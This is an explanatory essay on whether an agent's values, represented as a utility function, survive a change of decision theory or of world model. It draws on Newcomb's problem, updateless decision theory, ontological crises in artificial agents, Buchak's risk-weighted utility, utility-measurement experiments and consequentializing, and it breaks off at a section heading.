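# Can a utility function be carried over to a new decision theory or a new ontology?

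## What a utility function is, and what can change around it

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and a decision rule combines those numbers with probabilities to rank options. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what people want, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to specify a machine's goal. A utility function depends on a vocabulary for describing outcomes, and it affects behavior only through a decision rule that turns its numbers into a choice.

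An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and states in which its model describes the world. It can change when the agent learns that the world consists of different things than it had supposed. An agent's *decision theory* is the rule that turns its beliefs and values into choices. (The academic field that studies such rules has the same name.) The agent may adopt a new one if it concludes that it has been choosing badly. In either case, the old utility function was part of a system that included the ontology or decision theory the agent has now replaced, and it is not obvious what happens to the values in it.

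### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Most philosophers treat a preference for one option over another as a judgment that it is more desirable, which explains a person's choices, though some economists identify preference with the choices themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she can compare every pair of options and her preferences never run in a circle, numbers can represent her ordering. Any numbers will do as long as the holiday she prefers gets the higher one.

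To weigh risks, an agent needs utilities that measure how far apart its options are, as well as their order. If four options have utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5, an even chance of the options at 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of those at 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the agent prefers the first gamble. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the agent now prefers the second gamble.

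Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, obtained such numbers from lotteries. Suppose we offer the traveller a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and adjust the chances until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale, so if Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. This calculation uses *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

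EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

If a travel agent offers to swap her Bangkok ticket for a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam, she keeps the ticket, because the flip has an expected utility of ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5, which is less than the ticket's 0.75.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok gets 4 and the coin flip gets 3, so she still keeps the ticket. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. More generally, we can replace u with u′ = a·u + b, where a is greater than zero. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one, the expected utility of every lottery becomes a·EU + b, and no ranking changes. In this sense, utilities are fixed only up to scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. Every admissible scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility.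 For this traveller, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is always three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

It follows that no option has an absolute utility, and that two people's utilities can't be compared without a further assumption. A second traveller might share all of the first's preferences, including those over lotteries, but see Cardiff as only the least bad option, while the first would be delighted to go there.

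The lottery method assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this is justified if her preferences meet certain conditions. They must be complete and free of circles, as before. They must also be continuous, so that for any option between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. Finally, they must satisfy independence: if she likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she must still do so when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third prize. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. If the traveller's do not, the 0.75 may measure something other than how good Bangkok is.

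### Outcomes, model and rule

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory divides a choice into states, outcomes and acts. When someone decides whether to take an umbrella on a stroll, the *states* are rain and no rain, which she can't control. The *outcomes* are a very comfortable stroll, a comfortable one with the umbrella to carry, and a miserable wet one. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state. The theory's rule combines her beliefs about the states with her desires about the outcomes by weighting the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state that yields it.

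We can change these parts one at a time. A person who enjoys getting soaked has different values but may share the model and the rule. A very cautious person may share the model and the values but choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad, and so carry an umbrella no matter how unlikely rain is. A physicist might replace the model with one that contains only air pressure, water vapour and droplets, in which no state is labelled "miserable wet stroll".

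In practice, the separation is less clean than the scheme suggests. Savage's axioms require an outcome to be equally good in whatever state it occurs. "I drink lemonade this weekend" does not meet this requirement, because lemonade is better on a hot day. The outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". What an agent can value therefore depends on the distinctions in its model, and an agent whose model left out the weather could not state this preference.

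Savage's scheme also separates ends from means. The stroller values comfort for itself and the umbrella only as a way of getting it. Strictly, only outcomes have utilities, while an act has an expected utility derived from those utilities and her beliefs. If she learns that the umbrella leaks, she recalculates and leaves it at home, but she likes comfort as much as before. The difficulty lies in carrying over the ends, since derived values can be recalculated from the old ends and a new model.

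Not every theory distinguishes the values of ends from the values of means. In Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, agents desire and believe propositions, and acts are propositions that the agent can make true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that proposition. Those ways may themselves be uncertain prospects that could be true in different ways, so the function doesn't show which propositions are valued as means and which as ends. Someone who wanted to carry only the ends into a new model would apparently have to identify them some other way.

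### Three decision theories and Newcomb's problem

The formula for expected utility does not specify which probabilities to use when the act itself bears on what is likely. *Causal decision theory* rates an act by what it would cause, so it uses the probability that a state would come about if the agent did the act. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by how good the news of its being done would be, so it uses the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act. The two rules agree on most choices. Studying for an exam, for example, both helps to bring about a pass and is good news about the result. The rules differ when an act is a sign of something that it does not bring about.

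The standard case comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this and must choose after the being has made its prediction.

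| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose utility equals dollars and the being is right 99% of the time. In the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. In the causal calculation, the choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so whatever probability q the agent gives to the million being there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

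Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Opinion was still split in a 2020 survey, in which 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the reply that the being rewards irrationality, and that anyone who walks off with the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A causal decision theorist can still grant that it is rational to cultivate, beforehand, a disposition to take one box, while holding that the act itself is irrational.

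*Updateless decision theory* removes the gap between disposition and act. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the online forum LessWrong, proposed it in 2009. An agent using it picks the policy that looks best from its prior, before any observation, and then follows that policy. A policy is a complete mapping f from possible inputs to outputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives the expected utility of a policy as EU(f) = Σ M(f,E)·U(E), where E ranges over the ways the world might run and M(f,E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f. The agent finds the mapping f\* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving input X, returns f\*(X).

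In Newcomb's problem the updateless agent takes one box, as the evidential agent does, so a different case is needed to tell them apart. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. When the coin lands heads, the updateless agent pays, while causal and evidential agents see only a loss of $100 and refuse. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* adds the condition that the agents who refuse set aside the thought that they might be the predictor's simulation.

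All these calculations used the same dollar amounts. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished causal from evidential theory in 1978, likewise calculated both kinds of expected value from a single assessment of fully specified outcomes. It is harder to carry a utility function over unchanged to updateless decision theory, which changes the ontology along with the rule. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) treats the physical universe as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine, and it assigns utilities to whole execution histories of such programs. A person who cares about money or friends has to translate these concerns into preferences over execution histories before applying the rule, and Dai called a faithful translation "a second major open problem".

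### The robot that collected spare change

In 2012 Dai illustrated a change of ontology with a story about a robot that finds and collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects with shapes and colours, some school physics, and a rudimentary psychology for the people and pets. Its utility function takes states of this model as input, and at first the robot works as intended. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function now receives particles instead of a list of household objects, so it throws an error, and the program that controls the robot crashes.

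De Blanc (2011) named this kind of problem an ontological crisis, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and understands temperature through the movement of atoms. If the agent is given a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it no longer has an obvious way to evaluate any state. De Blanc proposed looking for a probabilistic map from the new model's states to the old model's states.

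Dai was interested in people, whose everyday models contain themselves, other people and inanimate matter. In these models, someone's pain is almost a label attached to that person, but physics contains no such labels. Dai thinks people get by because they keep their everyday model and values and use physics only for particular calculations. He doubted this would still work if people could have many copies or merge into group minds. LessWrong's glossary entry gives a more familiar example, a believer losing faith in God. Dai thought this was a mild case, if it was one at all, because the new ontology is just the old one with the number of gods set to zero.

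Dai connected this problem with two others in *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, a post that he kept in draft for six years:

- An *ontological crisis* is the situation of an agent whose values use terms that its new model of the world lacks.
- The *partial utility function problem* arises when the function returns "I don't know" for some states even of the old model, as Dai's own does when the number of people gets large enough.
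- The *decision theory upgrade problem* is the question whether and how an agent that replaces its decision theory can carry its values into the new one.

Dai adds in a parenthesis that the ontological crisis could count as an instance of the upgrade problem. He does not argue for this, but his broad use of "decision theory" suggests a reason. He describes humans as running several decision procedures at once, including habits learned from reward, social roles, moral rules, and a rough consequentialism that uses a model to predict results and then compares them. (The values in roles and rules may not take the form of a utility function.) On this account, the model is part of the consequentialist procedure, so replacing the model means replacing the procedure. Someone who does this faces the same question about the procedure's values as someone who gives up a role or a rule.

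One reader asked Dai why an agent that can use its old decision theory to see that the theory is inadequate could not also use it to work out what should replace it. This may sometimes be possible. A causal agent, for example, can work out by causal reasoning that it would benefit from becoming a different sort of agent. But the robot cannot do this, because its old utility function returns an error for every state in the new model, which gives it no basis for choosing one replacement over another.

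An agent in this position faces two questions. The first is whether a transfer exists, meaning an assignment of values in the new terms that agrees with the old values wherever those were defined. The second is whether anything picks out one transfer as correct. Suppose the robot's owner repairs it and finds two ways of recognising a coin among the particles, one by metal and shape, the other by whether people would accept the thing as payment. Both methods identify every coin the robot has ever collected, but they classify a coin that the mint has withdrawn from circulation differently. The old utility function doesn't determine which method is right, because it treated "coin" as a basic, unanalysed term.

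## Do the utility numbers mean the same under a different decision rule?

Unlike the robot, an agent that changes its decision rule but keeps its model of the world can still use its old utility function to assign a number to every outcome. But those numbers came from a procedure that assumed the old rule, so using them with a new rule may lead to choices that the agent has no reason to make.

### What a representation theorem proves

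The traveller's 0.75 for Bangkok rested on the assumption that she values a lottery at its expected utility. Economists and philosophers defend such assumptions with a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity built from utilities and, usually, probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as known. Savage's derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, such as taking or leaving an umbrella.

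A theorem of this kind proves that suitable utilities exist and that they are unique apart from scale and zero point. The uniqueness holds only among functions used in the theorem's own formula. Suppose we give the traveller's holidays new numbers, each equal to 16 raised to the power of the old utility: 1 for Amsterdam, 8 for Bangkok and 16 for Cardiff. Suppose she also ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric mean, which raises each number to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. A 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam then scores 16^¾ × 1^¼ = 8, the same as Bangkok, so she is still indifferent between them. Every other lottery also keeps its place in her ranking, because its new score is 16 raised to the power of its old expected utility.

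The two descriptions give the traveller different utilities, and no choice she could make would show which description is right. On the old scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as large as the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. On the new scale, the first step is slightly smaller than the second, 7 against 8. The two sets of utilities also aren't interchangeable. If we put the new utilities of 1, 8 and 16 into the expected-utility formula, a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff scores 8.5 and the Bangkok ticket scores 8, although she prefers the ticket.

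### One indifference, two utilities

The geometric mean was an artificial rival, since it leads to the same choices as expected utility once each rule has its own numbers. Other rivals lead to different choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser can be cautious about money only if her utility function flattens as the sums grow. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, gives caution a place of its own. Her agent has a *risk function* r, which she applies to probabilities. If a gamble has probability p of the better of two outcomes, its risk-weighted expected utility is

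REU = u(worse) + r(p)·(u(better) − u(worse))

The agent starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). With more than two outcomes, she adds the improvements one step at a time, weighting each by r of her chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. As the philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), Buchak's theory therefore permits every preference that expected utility theory permits, and many others. If r(p) = p², improvements get less weight than their probability, and the agent is risk-averse.

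Suppose someone is indifferent between $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, with u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. Under expected utility, the flip has a value of ½, so u($40) = 0.5. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the flip has a value of (½)² = 0.25, so u($40) = 0.25. Each number reproduces the indifference only under its own rule.

| Rule | u($40) | Value of the coin flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
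| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 0.25 | 0.25 | Indifferent |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 0.5 | 0.25 | Takes the $40 |
| Expected utility | 0.25 | 0.5 | Takes the coin flip |

The errors run in opposite directions because one counts the person's caution twice and the other doesn't count it at all. The 0.5 already includes her caution, and the risk-weighted rule adds it again, so she would demand a 71% chance of the $100 before giving up her $40. The 0.25 doesn't include it, because the risk function accounts for it separately. Expected utility has no risk function, so she would gamble the $40 on any chance above 25%.

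Asking about more gambles can separate utility from attitude to risk, but a single indifference can't, since any u and r with u($40) = r(½) will fit it. Suppose Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² describes this person, so u($40) = 0.25, and we offer her an even chance of $100 or $40. This gamble is worth 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.4375 to her, the same as a 66% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. An analyst who assumes expected utility will solve ½ + ½·u($40) = 0.66 and conclude that u($40) is 0.32. The same analyst concluded from the earlier question that it was 0.5, so no expected-utility function fits all of her preferences.

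The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known preferences of this sort in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u($0) = 0, the certain million has higher expected utility only if 0.11·u($1m) exceeds 0.10·u($5m), and the second preference requires the reverse. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and u($1m) = 1 yields both preferences whenever u($5m) is between 1.21 and 2.99. Someone with these preferences who switches to expected utility must give up at least one of them, and needs some way to decide which.

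### Summary of preferences or strength of desire

Suppose the person with the $40 comes to think that she ought to maximise expected utility. Should she use 0.5 and go on as before, or 0.25 and start taking the coin flip? The answer depends on what a utility is. Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* distinguishes formalist, constructive realist and non-constructive realist interpretations. For a formalist, utilities are only a convenient notation for preferences. A constructive realist takes them to be real features of an agent that consist in her preferences. A non-constructive realist thinks that an agent desires things with some strength regardless of what she chooses, and that her preferences are evidence of that strength.

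James Dreier has defended a view on which preferences come first and utilities are whatever numbers represent them in the expected-utility formula. John Broome recommended in 1991 that economists use "utility" only for the value of a function that represents preferences, and ask separately whether it measures how good things are. On this understanding, the convert has no quantity to carry over. The 0.5 and the 0.25 represent the same indifference in different formulas, so moving a number from one formula to the other is a mistake in translation.

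This view avoids the puzzle about which number is the true one, but it gives the convert very little help. If she keeps all her preferences, her new rule can't change any of her choices, so she hasn't really adopted it. If she gives some up, she needs a reason to drop those and not others, which a summary of her preferences can't provide. She might keep only her preferences among certain outcomes, but those only rank the outcomes, and any u($40) between 0 and 1 fits the ranking. The view also makes it hard to describe an ordinary change of character. A man who becomes more cautious in middle age may want money, health and company as much as he used to, but anyone who identifies utility with an expected-utility summary of his preferences has to say that his utilities have changed.

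Buchak's theory can describe him easily, because it separates how much an agent wants each outcome from how the agent weighs better and worse possibilities against each other. If utility is strength of desire, it should stay fixed when the decision rule changes, so the convert whom Buchak's rule described correctly should keep her utility of 0.25 and start taking the coin flip.

It is hard to say what fixes the strength of a desire. In a 1994 article, the economist Peter Wakker quoted Kenneth Arrow's view that utilities derived from gambles do not measure "some intrinsic amount of good", and that cardinal utility under certainty is "a meaningless concept anyway". (A utility is *cardinal* if differences between its values mean something.) A person can perhaps feel that she wants $100 much more than $40. It is less clear that she can feel she wants it four times as much, or that what she feels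 is the same quantity that belongs in a formula with probabilities. Broome was inclined to think that our idea of how much better one thing is than another comes partly from weighing them under uncertainty. If he is right, strength of desire depends partly on the decision rule.

Pettigrew raised a different difficulty in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). If an agent violates expected utility theory, her preferences among acts don't match her estimates of their value. The person whose utility for $40 is 0.25 is indifferent between $40 and the coin flip, even though she can expect the flip to bring her twice as much utility on average, 0.5. Buchak answers that an average describes a long run of choices, while a single choice yields one outcome, and that a reasonable person may care about the worst case as well as the average.

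Pettigrew's own strategy is to keep expected utility and redescribe the outcomes. Having nothing after turning down a certain $40 may be worse than merely having nothing. If the person's utilities for $40 and $100 are 0.25 and 1, giving this outcome a utility of −0.5 restores the indifference, since ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25. This preserves the old choices only by changing the utility function, which now ranks outcomes that include the gambles that produced them.

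### Measuring utility without assuming expected utility

Arrow's scepticism would be much less convincing if we could measure utility without relying on one decision rule. The usual methods rely on expected utility. In a *certainty-equivalent* question, the analyst offers a gamble, and the subject names the certain amount that would be just as good. In a *probability-equivalent* question, the analyst offers a certain amount, and the subject names the chance of winning the prize that would be just as good. In both, the analyst then solves the expected-utility equation to find the utility.

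In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a *trade-off method* from which the probabilities drop out. They asked 54 students and medical residents to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and choosing between two operations. The common operation would give them 5 more years of life with disease 1 and 6 with disease 2. The new one would give only 2 years with disease 1, but x₁ years with disease 2. Each subject named the x₁ that made the operations equally good. Writing s for the weight that the subject puts on disease 2, the answer implies

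s·(u(x₁) − u(6)) = (1 − s)·(u(5) − u(2))

Next, the experimenters replaced the 6 years with x₁ and asked for an x₂ that restored indifference. The right-hand side stays the same, so u(x₂) − u(x₁) must equal u(x₁) − u(6), whatever s is. Repeating the question produces a series of outcomes equally spaced in utility. The weight s can be a probability, as in expected utility, or a distorted probability, provided it stays the same across questions. In theories where s depends on which outcome is better, having disease 2 must also remain better than having the other disease. Buchak's formula has this form, with s = r(p), so under these conditions the method recovers the same utilities whether the subject follows her rule or expected utility.

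Among the 41 subjects whose answers Wakker and Deneffe kept, the ladder ran on average from 6 years to 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5. The first step of 5.3 years was therefore worth about as much to them as the last step of 8.4 years. If they had been maximising expected utility, the other two methods would have given the same utilities. The certainty equivalents would have matched the three middle rungs, but they averaged 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years. The 20 subjects who answered probability-equivalent questions would have named chances of 25%, 50% and 75%, but they named 53.5%, 69.8% and 87.5%.

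A similar experiment on money, with 36 usable subjects, found no significant gap between trade-offs and certainty equivalents, though the probabilities were again too high. People were more cautious about years of life than about money, but their trade-off curves for the two were similar. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution came from departures from expected utility and had little to do with how much people valued the outcomes. The trade-off questions always came first because their answers were needed to construct the others, so the experiment can't rule out an order effect.

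Another approach is to ask the usual questions and correct the answers afterwards. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985), John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker compared certainty equivalents with probability equivalents, using a consistency test that should hold even if people distort probabilities. Probability questions gave systematically higher utilities, so distorted probabilities alone could not explain the gap. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (2001), Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker added loss aversion. Under prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and they mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain.

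The $40 example shows how large the corrections can be. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people typically weight a 50% chance of a gain as 0.42 and a 50% chance of a loss as 0.45, and that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. If the person named $40 as the certain equivalent of the coin flip, every outcome counts as a gain, and u($40) = 0.42. If we fixed the $40 and she named the 50%, she probably thought of the $40 as already hers. The flip could then bring a loss as well as a gain, and the corrected utility is 0.42 / (0.42 + 2.25 × 0.45), or about 0.29. The 0.42 is close to what it would be if each dollar were worth the same to her. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² gave 0.25, which would make each of the last sixty dollars worth twice as much, on average, as each of the first forty. That is hard to believe, which suggests that p² is too cautious a risk function for this person.

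Bleichrodt and colleagues analysed 48 people's answers to all three kinds of question, and their corrections removed the discrepancy between certainty and probability equivalents. They proposed using the corrected utilities in the expected-utility formula when advising people, which transfers the utilities from one decision rule to another. A doctor who used this method would assume that the patient chooses by prospect theory, work out from that what the patient wants, and recommend the treatment with the highest expected utility. This makes sense if the distortions are errors the patient would be glad to correct. But if they express a considered attitude to risk, as Buchak thinks they can, the doctor has discarded something the patient cares about.

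Later tests have given the corrections qualified support. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker compared utilities from gambles with direct judgments of strength of preference in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (2005). They built trade-off ladders for 47 economics students, starting from 5,000 French francs. They then asked the students, without any gambles, for amounts that would make each further improvement feel as large as the first. The two utility curves did not differ significantly at any step. For 34 of the students, they also obtained certainty equivalents for gambles with a 2/3 chance of the better prize. The utilities calculated from these under expected utility differed significantly from the other measurements (p = 0.001). When the researchers replaced the 2/3 with its typical weight of 0.51, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.6).

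This is about the best evidence there is for a strength of desire that people consult both when they gamble and when they don't. But the sums were hypothetical, the first step in the judgments of strength was taken from the gambling answers, and a failure to find a difference among 47 people does not prove that none exists. Abdellaoui and colleagues also mention that correcting with prospect theory made the disagreement worse for another method, in which subjects match the probabilities of two gambles. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) reports a similar result from 65 students in Murcia, who valued two states of ill health by five methods. Prospect theory fitted best overall, but it improved on expected utility only when one of the options was certain, not when both were gambles.

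### Causal and evidential theory can share one valuation

Carrying a utility function between causal and evidential decision theory is much easier. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce treats both theories as averaging the same utilities, which are assigned to complete worlds that settle everything the agent cares about. The theories differ only in the probabilities they use as weights. Joyce proves a representation theorem general enough to cover both.

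Newcomb's problem shows what the utilities and the decision rule each contribute, even when utility is not proportional to money. Suppose getting nothing has utility 0, $1,000 has 0.01, $1,000,000 has 0.999 and $1,001,000 has 1, so that the agent values an extra thousand dollars more when it is all she gets. The predictor is again right 99% of the time. For the causal calculation, suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there.

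| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.989 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.020 |
| Causal | 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4995 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 |

The rules recommend different acts, and the four utilities are the same in both rows. As in the dollar version, the causal rule recommends the same act however likely the million is to be there.

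Utilities carry over between causal and evidential decision theory because the two rules agree about ordinary lotteries. An agent's choice of ticket neither affects which number wins nor gives her evidence about it, so both rules use the same probabilities and arrive at the same utilities. They disagree only in cases like Newcomb's problem, which aren't needed to measure utilities. Buchak and expected utility theorists disagree about how to evaluate even simple gambles like coin flips, so their dispute directly affects the measurements.

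The shared valuation has to be of complete worlds, however. Jeffrey's theory also gives desirabilities to less specific propositions, such as "I take one box", by averaging over the worlds where they are true. The two theories may calculate these averages differently, so someone who switches theories would have to carry over the values of worlds and recalculate the rest.

### Uncertainty about which rule is right

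William MacAskill's 2016 article *Smokers, Psychos, and Decision-Theoretic Uncertainty* proposes that an agent who is unsure which decision theory to follow should treat this like other uncertainty. She multiplies the value of each act under each theory by her confidence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total. Robert Nozick made a related suggestion in 1993, after noticing that people's answers to Newcomb's problem shift with the amount in the transparent box. Someone who would take only the opaque box when the transparent box holds a dollar may well take both when it holds almost a million. This is reasonable for an agent who gives some credence to both causal and evidential decision theory, since the stakes differ between them.

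Such totals make sense only if a unit of causal value and a unit of evidential value are the same size. In the example, taking one box leads by 0.969 on the evidential calculation, and taking both leads by 0.0055 on the causal one. If we add these without rescaling, the agent should take one box once her confidence in evidential theory reaches about 0.6%. But the theories don't determine how to compare their units, and multiplying all causal values by 200 raises that threshold to about 53% without changing any causal recommendation.

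A defender of MacAskill's proposal can reply that the theories have a natural common unit, since both average the same utilities of the same worlds. This unit seems the obvious choice, but it isn't the only one, because two theorists can agree about how good every world is and disagree about how strong a reason a given difference in causal expected value provides. In the parallel debate about moral uncertainty, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman (2014) defended acting on the moral theory one finds most credible. They objected that some rival views need a non-arbitrary method for comparing value across theories, which theirs does not. The equivalent rule for decision theories would also need no common scale, but it would give up the sensitivity to stakes that made MacAskill's proposal attractive.

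If the agent is instead unsure whether to follow expected utility or Buchak's rule, even the natural unit is in doubt. Suppose she gives each theory 50% confidence and must choose between $40 and the coin flip. If u($40) is 0.25, the flip is better by 0.25 under expected utility and the options are equal under Buchak's rule, so she should take the flip. If u($40) is 0.5, the options are equal under expected utility and the $40 is better by 0.25 under Buchak's rule, so she should keep the money. She can't combine the two theories until she decides what her utilities are, and her original indifference between the $40 and the flip is compatible with both numbers.

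## Turning rules, roles and habits into a utility function

The person with the $40 had preferences among gambles that a utility function could represent, even if more than one function fitted them. Much of what people do is harder to represent this way. Suppose a woman visits her old neighbour every Sunday, partly from habit, partly because she once promised to, and partly because she thinks of herself as a good friend. Then she reads some decision theory and decides to choose only by forecasting consequences. The neighbour's memory is failing and he forgets each visit within the hour, so she calculates that an afternoon at the food bank would do more good, and she stops visiting him. It isn't obvious whether she has corrected a mistake or lost something she cared about.

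### What the forecasting part may leave out

In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai suggests that people who want to become a bit more consequentialist, meaning that they judge acts more by their results, may need to translate their values from the habits, roles and rules they are giving up. These people usually see no decision theory upgrade problem, because they assume that the part of them that weighs consequences already holds their real values. Dai is not sure this assumption is safe. Moving from everyday weighing of consequences to updateless decision theory clearly requires a translation of values, and the step from acting out a role to weighing consequences doesn't seem very different to Dai.

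The analogy is open to objection, because updateless theory replaces everyday outcomes with execution histories of programs, whereas the Sunday visitor keeps her everyday model, which still contains promises and friends. She can count a broken promise as a bad result, but she may leave it out, and she may find the omission hard to notice. If she asks whether she lost anything by giving up the visits, she will answer by forecasting consequences, the same method that led her to give them up.

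In the comments, Zvi Mowshowitz, a regular LessWrong writer, went further than Dai. He thought the assumption was almost always wrong in important ways, and that people in their own community commonly lost important values because of it. When someone asked for an example, a later commenter offered Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud in 2023. Another commenter said it was easy to find people who consider only short-term or easily observed consequences. This is a milder complaint, because better forecasting would fix the problem. Bankman-Fried could be an example of either problem, depending on whether he had stopped valuing honesty or had misjudged the consequences of dishonesty.

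Another commenter thought that weighing consequences is safe if the agent evaluates whole histories of the world rather than states, and asked what value such a scheme could fail to capture. The state of the world on Sunday evening includes a stocked food bank and a neighbour who remembers nothing. The history also includes a promise made in March and broken in June, so a utility function over histories can take the promise into account. But there is a utility function over histories for any pattern of behaviour, because we can assign 1 to the histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. The woman who visits every Sunday maximises one such function, and the woman who has stopped visiting maximises another. A utility function over histories can therefore represent her values, but she still has to work out which function does.

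Another comment proposed a way to look for it. The agent lists scenarios, weights them by importance, and compares what the old and new decision theories would do in each. The loss is larger when the new choice is certainly wrong or very wrong according to the old theory. The agent switches if the new theory's greater simplicity outweighs the average loss. This would probably preserve the Sunday visits, but it would also preserve some mistakes. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receive the tray they did *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. A theory fitted to their choices would imply that they want fewer treats. The agent also needs to decide which scenarios are important and how much error to accept for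 a gain in simplicity, and these are value judgments too.

### Rewriting a rule as a ranking

Moral philosophers have studied the same kind of translation. To *consequentialise* a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that choosing the best one always matches the theory's verdicts. James Dreier stated the basic method in 1993, which is to count any feature of an act that is relevant under the theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise is a bad consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical version, which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives.

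Philosophers do this for different reasons. Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialist and other moral theories is unimportant. Douglas Portmore is drawn to the idea that what we ought to do depends on which outcomes we ought to prefer, and wants to keep it without accepting that we may kill an innocent person for a small gain in total happiness. Seth Lazar's reason is practical, and closest to Dai's concern. Once his moral theory is a ranking, he can combine it with probabilities to work out what it implies when the facts are uncertain.

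Suppose a moral theory says that a man should turn his daughter in to the police, but it seems clear that he ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. A ranking taken straight from the theory's verdicts would put turning her in higher. Portmore would instead reconsider both judgments until they fit together, and might give up the theory's verdict. The Sunday visitor could do the same with her promise. She would then be revising her values as she carried them over. That may be sensible, but she could no longer test the result by whether it reproduces her old choices.

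### A ban on killing

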